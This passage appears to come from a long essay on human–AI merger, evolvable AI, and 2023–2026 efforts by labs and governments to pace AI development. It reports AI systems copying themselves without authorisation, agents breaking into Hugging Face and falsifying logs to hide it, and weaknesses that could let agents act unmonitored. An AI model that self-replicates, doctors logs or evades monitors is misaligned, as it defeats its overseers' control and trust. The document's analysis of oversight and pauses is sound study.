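About 88% of mothers then have the sociable kind. If nine daughters in ten instead receive assistants supplied by a company, half of them sociable and half solitary, the sociable share never rises above about 51%, however many generations pass. The assistants affect family size just as much as before, but there is too little inheritance for the effect to build up.

The third condition determines whether the partners' interests coincide. If an assistant spreads only when its user has children, a version that made people lonely and childless would tend to disappear. But if it also spreads by download, that version could still become the most popular. Today's assistants spread by download, so traits that help them spread can harm their users' families.

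Brain implants fail the same test. A woman who extended her mind as Kurzweil hopes would have merged with a machine in his sense, but her baby would be born without the extension. Families could also meet all three conditions with an ordinary phone, because the biological test depends on descent and not on how closely a machine connects to anyone's brain.

### Evolving AI without a human partner

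Szathmáry also thinks AI could bring about a major transition, but humans might not be part of the new individual. In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in PNAS, he, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels discuss AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, describes a possible shift in the units and substrates of evolution. They agree with Rainey that heritable variation and copying are what matter. They mainly fear that AI will evolve outside human control, whereas Rainey asks when humans and AI would evolve together.

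The difference affects what people should do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to restrict replication, treat variants of AI models as genetic material and prevent deception from helping a system spread. Restricting replication would block the separate AI lineages in Rainey's second scenario. It might not stop families from handing down AI assistants, because parents would copy them deliberately. Such an assistant could remain under human control, so it would not be the emergency the three researchers have in mind. It is still close to Rainey's clearest candidate for a merger.

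In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also disagree with Boudry about how soon to worry. They point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, though they acknowledge that this is not yet a result of evolution. They add that even people who control the breeding of AI can make a disastrous mistake, because they have to judge a complex system by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. This is a strong point, since a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests.

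Müller and colleagues conclude that regulators should act on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. But they would first have to know which systems to restrict. Rana and Singh (2026) note in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between controlled breeding and open evolution will be difficult to govern without measurable thresholds.

### Whether the merged being would still be us

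Meeting the biological criteria for a single evolutionary individual would not make a human and an AI one mind. A beehive reproduces as a unit, but that doesn't mean a single mind experiences everything its bees do. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation a human–AI individual would need to be a cognitive individual as well.

It also would not settle whether the merged being was a continuation of the woman. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) separates structural continuity, which concerns what persists through a change, from recognition, which is the decision to treat something later as the heir. The framework applies to any kind of succession, including that of AI systems that people copy or retrain.

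Take a characteristic γ, such as honesty, and a change f. Shkrob writes R_f(γ) for the set of later characteristics that could count as descendants of γ. Over a series of changes, γ has one of three statuses:

1. It is dead if the set of descendants is empty at some stage.
2. It is preserved if there is exactly one descendant at every stage.
3. It is diluted if there is always at least one descendant and at some stage more than one.

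These statuses depend on how finely one describes the system, and they don't determine which descendant should inherit. Shkrob illustrates this with algebra. x² + 1 can't be factored using real numbers, but with complex numbers it factors into (x − i)(x + i). Swapping i and −i everywhere leaves the algebra unchanged, so no rule based on the algebra alone can pick one factor as the heir. The same holds for two exact copies of an AI agent with authority to sign contracts. If only one may keep that authority, someone has to supply an outside rule, such as choosing the copy named in a particular launch record.

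Merger brings the opposite problem, because two things become one. If two characteristics share a single descendant, Shkrob's definitions count each as preserved even though the distinction between them is lost. He says that the framework doesn't classify this kind of convergence and would need an extension to cover a successor formed from several predecessors. He outlines that extension without proof.

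The dispute about merger concerns this gap. Suppose a woman is careful with money, while her AI assistant tends to recommend its maker's products. After years together, they share one habit of deciding what to buy. This habit descends from both tendencies, but if the pair now buys whatever the company sells, her carefulness no longer affects their choices.

Legal recognition can't repair that loss. A court might rule that the pair owns her house and may cast her vote, but that wouldn't settle how much of her remained. Whoever controlled the court could also rule in their own favour, and after a merger that might be the machine part.

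### Whether merger rules out a takeover

Kurzweil reassured people that they can't lose their place to machines they have become. Mitochondria are a counterexample to the general idea that merging protects against this loss. Their ancestor became part of a new individual, and its descendants live in nearly all animal and plant cells, but the nucleus controls most of what they do. Humans who merged with AI in the same way would be disempowered.

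Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same position. Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the lineage that starts a transition will control the result, and having made AI would not protect people. Control would go to whichever part was best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. The family's assistant already handles much of the information, but the mother still decides whether to have a child and whether to copy the assistant.

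One ancient merger between cells is not enough to predict that humans and AI will merge, and if they did, humans could end up in the role of the nucleus. Rainey also allows that humans and separate AI lineages might form a looser partnership in which both keep some autonomy. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that his paper does not predict a transition. Losing independence also does not harm a bacterium as it could harm people, because a bacterium has no plans to give up.

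People have plans, so anyone who offers merger as an alternative to takeover needs to say who would control the copying and whether a person could leave. A woman who can delete her AI assistant and raise her daughter without it is still its user. But if her great-granddaughter could not find work, choose a partner or raise a child without one, she might be free to leave yet unable to live independently, like a mitochondrion outside its cell.

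## Attempts to slow the transition, and what they show about inevitability (2023–2026)

People who call machine succession evolutionary often mean that competition makes it impossible to stop. Several companies in at least two rival countries are building advanced AI. A company that slows down falls behind and gains little safety, because the others will build the dangerous system anyway. Each company has a reason to continue even if all would prefer that everyone stopped, and an agreement to stop is unstable because whoever breaks it first gets ahead. Vinge reasoned this way in 1993, and Sutton's case for inevitability also starts from the lack of an authority over everyone.

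The argument would explain why Anthropic kept building AI after its head, Dario Amodei, warned about the risk. He said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

"Nobody can stop it" can mean that slowing AI is hard, because somebody would lose a lot of money or power. It can also mean that people never will slow it, which is a forecast about their behaviour, or that they can't, because nothing they could try would work. People who have repeatedly failed to do something will probably fail again, but they may still be able to do it. A single real pause is enough to refute the claim that companies can't pause, but not the forecast that they won't pause for long enough to matter.

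### How much of the work machines were doing

In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, assess its models and safety practices. The next month METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

People have disputed whether AI is speeding up AI research at all. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had saved them time. The models have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is a good reason to be wary of developers' own estimates.

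Even a true doubling of speed would not necessarily lead to the intelligence explosion Good described, which would require further gains with each new generation. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to "in the near future".

Machines were also doing skilled work in computer security, sometimes without permission. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI later had teams of agents try to escape from its own research environments, and they found flaws that people had missed, including one in a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on.

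By late 2026, subsumption was well under way in some fields, but succession was not, because people still decided whether the machines ran.

### Calls to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company that year.

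The institute's October 2025 statement went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. It too depended on governments to act. Another open letter followed in July 2026, and its title, "Pacing the Frontier", suggests a slower pace rather than a halt.

Signing a letter commits people to very little, so these letters are weak evidence about what anyone will do. In September 2026, however, the head of a leading company, Anthropic's Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for a slowdown. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei presented an essay of 30 November as its second part. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that there should be "evolving limits on how smart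 superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also wanted shared safety standards, so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, quotes both passages.

### What the companies did

The companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a coming model, Astra, could be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
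| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | The same |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to help build its successors | 14 days per model, announced on 30 November | To slow AI's improvement of itself |

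OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does. Unlike a two-week pause, this extra computing load lasts as long as the monitoring does. On 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back a significant number of training and evaluation jobs for Astra until they met the new security standards.

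The pauses were also narrow. During OpenAI's August pause, the company continued other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, about 7% of a year. Nobody outside the company could order it to stop or decide when it was safe to resume.

OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws its agents found before it resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes its conclusion that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. Three weeks later, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, described weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes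 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of choice, because Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. It is also about an eighth to a quarter of the 6 to 12 months that he thought was the most American companies might lead Chinese ones by.

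In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It delayed training nine months later anyway, so restraint evidently doesn't require a promise. But outsiders can't rely on restraint that a company may abandon at any time, which gives rivals less reason to copy it.

The 14-day wait adds little delay when a new model takes months to develop, but it would matter more if development sped up. If each model has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, however fast the machines work. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait would allow four. A fixed wait therefore prevents a runaway in which new generations arrive every few hours, but it doesn't limit how much each generation can improve on the last.

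Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, but his own company adopted only 14, which he said it might extend. This fits the argument about competition well. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public earlier in November, so it now had to answer to stock-market investors. They didn't seem alarmed, as the shares were up about 10% on the day he announced the delay, though a single day's price has many causes.

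Other companies had made no such commitment. On 1 December, the day after Amodei's essay, Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, an Amazon model that people can download, modify and run on their own machines. Amazon could stop offering it but could not get back the copies people had already downloaded.

### What governments did

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Donald Trump. It relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP describes the accord as voluntary and says Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A company that ignored it would break no law, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

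Washington and Beijing took a smaller step. Just before his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject of AI guardrails "exactly where it is", and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", China called them the "AI Dialogue", and both promised another exchange by the end of November.

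An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't slow AI development. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could manage, since China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

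Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the two agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and that this had nothing to do with competition. No written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

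This was a change, though perhaps not a large one, for a president who had refused in September to slow AI down. VOA also quotes him as declaring that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

His government was already controlling AI in another way, by deciding which advanced chips China could buy. On 16 November it tightened the limits, including on chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. It did this to stay ahead in the AI race, and some chips still get past the rules. But a government that can ration a rival's chips could also ration those its own companies use. This is a good reason to reject the claim that governments cannot slow AI, at least while the most capable systems need so many specialised chips.

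In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stronger measure that would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would have to suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements. Companies that violated the law could be broken up, and their executives could go to prison for decades. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January 2027. Superintelligence would be difficult to define, according to the article, because regulators would have to decide when gains across many separate abilities add up to it.

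The November elections made a law more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Many of those voters may have been thinking of noise and electricity bills, though. If Trump vetoed a ban, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. On the evidence of 2026, that probably won't happen soon.

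### Technologies that people held back

QOSHE's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) disputes Altman's 2019 remark to The New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible". Human reproductive cloning is a good test of this claim. Scottish researchers produced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell, in 1996. Chinese researchers had cloned monkeys by 2018, so there is little reason to think humans are impossible to clone, yet thirty years after Dolly nobody has shown that a cloned person exists.

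This happened without a world authority. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding, and the United States has never passed a federal ban. National laws, public disgust and the likelihood that a doctor who tried it would lose their career have been enough. So restraint across many countries doesn't always require a singleton.

The comparison with AI is weak because cloning gives a country no competitive advantage. A country that bans cloning loses nothing to a neighbour that allows it, since a cloned baby takes as long to grow up as any other. A country that bans advanced AI could fall behind in medicine, industry and war. The history of cloning shows that people can choose not to use a technology, but not that they can do so when a rival would benefit from using it.

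An earlier pause in genetic engineering is a closer match for the pauses of 2026. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous germs. No accident had prompted the request, and researchers generally complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued rules in June 1976, after which the experiments went ahead.

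Berg's moratorium covered a whole field and lasted much longer than any of the AI pauses. It was also easier to keep, because government institutes paid for much of the American research and could withdraw the money from anyone who broke the rules, and because hardly any companies were selling the results yet. AI companies get their money from customers and investors, who mostly want them to go faster.

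Asilomar also delayed a technology without stopping it, as most of its participants wanted. Amodei's proposals likewise aim to delay AI, not stop it. A slower pace might satisfy someone who fears that machines will escape control, if people use the time well, but someone who objects to succession itself would need the kind of refusal that has kept human cloning from happening.

### How believing it is inevitable can help make it so

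In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking with a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories and who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her he did not prefer this outcome, but superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point", and he feared a worse outcome, that everyone might die. She thought he sounded resigned, as if somebody else had already settled the question.

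Teslo found this way of thinking common in San Francisco and believes that people hold it sincerely, though she had lived there for only three weeks and doesn't claim to have surveyed anyone. She also points out that working close to a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting its effect on society. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is more suspicious, and criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. That story serves their interests, but they may still believe it, and it may be true.

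A simple model shows how such a belief can affect the outcome. Two laboratories each choose whether to pause, without knowing the other's choice. Each number measures how good a result is for the laboratory that is choosing.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Laboratory continues** | 2 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3q on average and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so pausing is better when q is more than a half. If both laboratories think there is a 90% chance that the other will pause, both pause and each gets 3. If both put the chance at 10%, both continue and each gets 1, and the prediction that nobody would stop comes true. The outcomes differ only because the laboratories' beliefs about each other differ.

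Now suppose that continuing while the rival pauses is worth 4, because the winner takes the whole market. Continuing is then worth 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1, which beats pausing however likely the laboratory thinks the rival is to pause. To make pausing the better choice, someone would have to change the payoffs, for example by fining a laboratory more than 1 for continuing.

It is unclear which version is closer to the truth. Altman and Brockman's request for shared standards and Amodei's support for a legal speed limit suggest that they would accept limits if everyone had to. But people who secretly preferred to win would have reason to say the same. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence, because the company waited six weeks even though no rival had agreed to do the same. Inspectors would help in both versions, by showing each laboratory whether its rivals had paused and by identifying which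 laboratories to fine. The weakness in 2026 was that companies could still resume work before any outsider had confirmed their repairs.

Not everyone near the top of the industry accepted the forecast. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA quotes him as concluding that "we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI" and that researchers would have to leave the "default path" to avoid one. He saw much the same danger as the man Teslo met, but took it as a reason to change course.

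People can expect superintelligence without being fatalists. An engineer who thinks it is coming may do more good by making it safer than by protesting. But superintelligence, unlike a natural disaster, is something people build, and the man Teslo met was helping to build what he said nobody could stop. The laboratory could easily replace him if he left alone, but it would have much more trouble if everyone there who disliked the outcome refused together to work on it.
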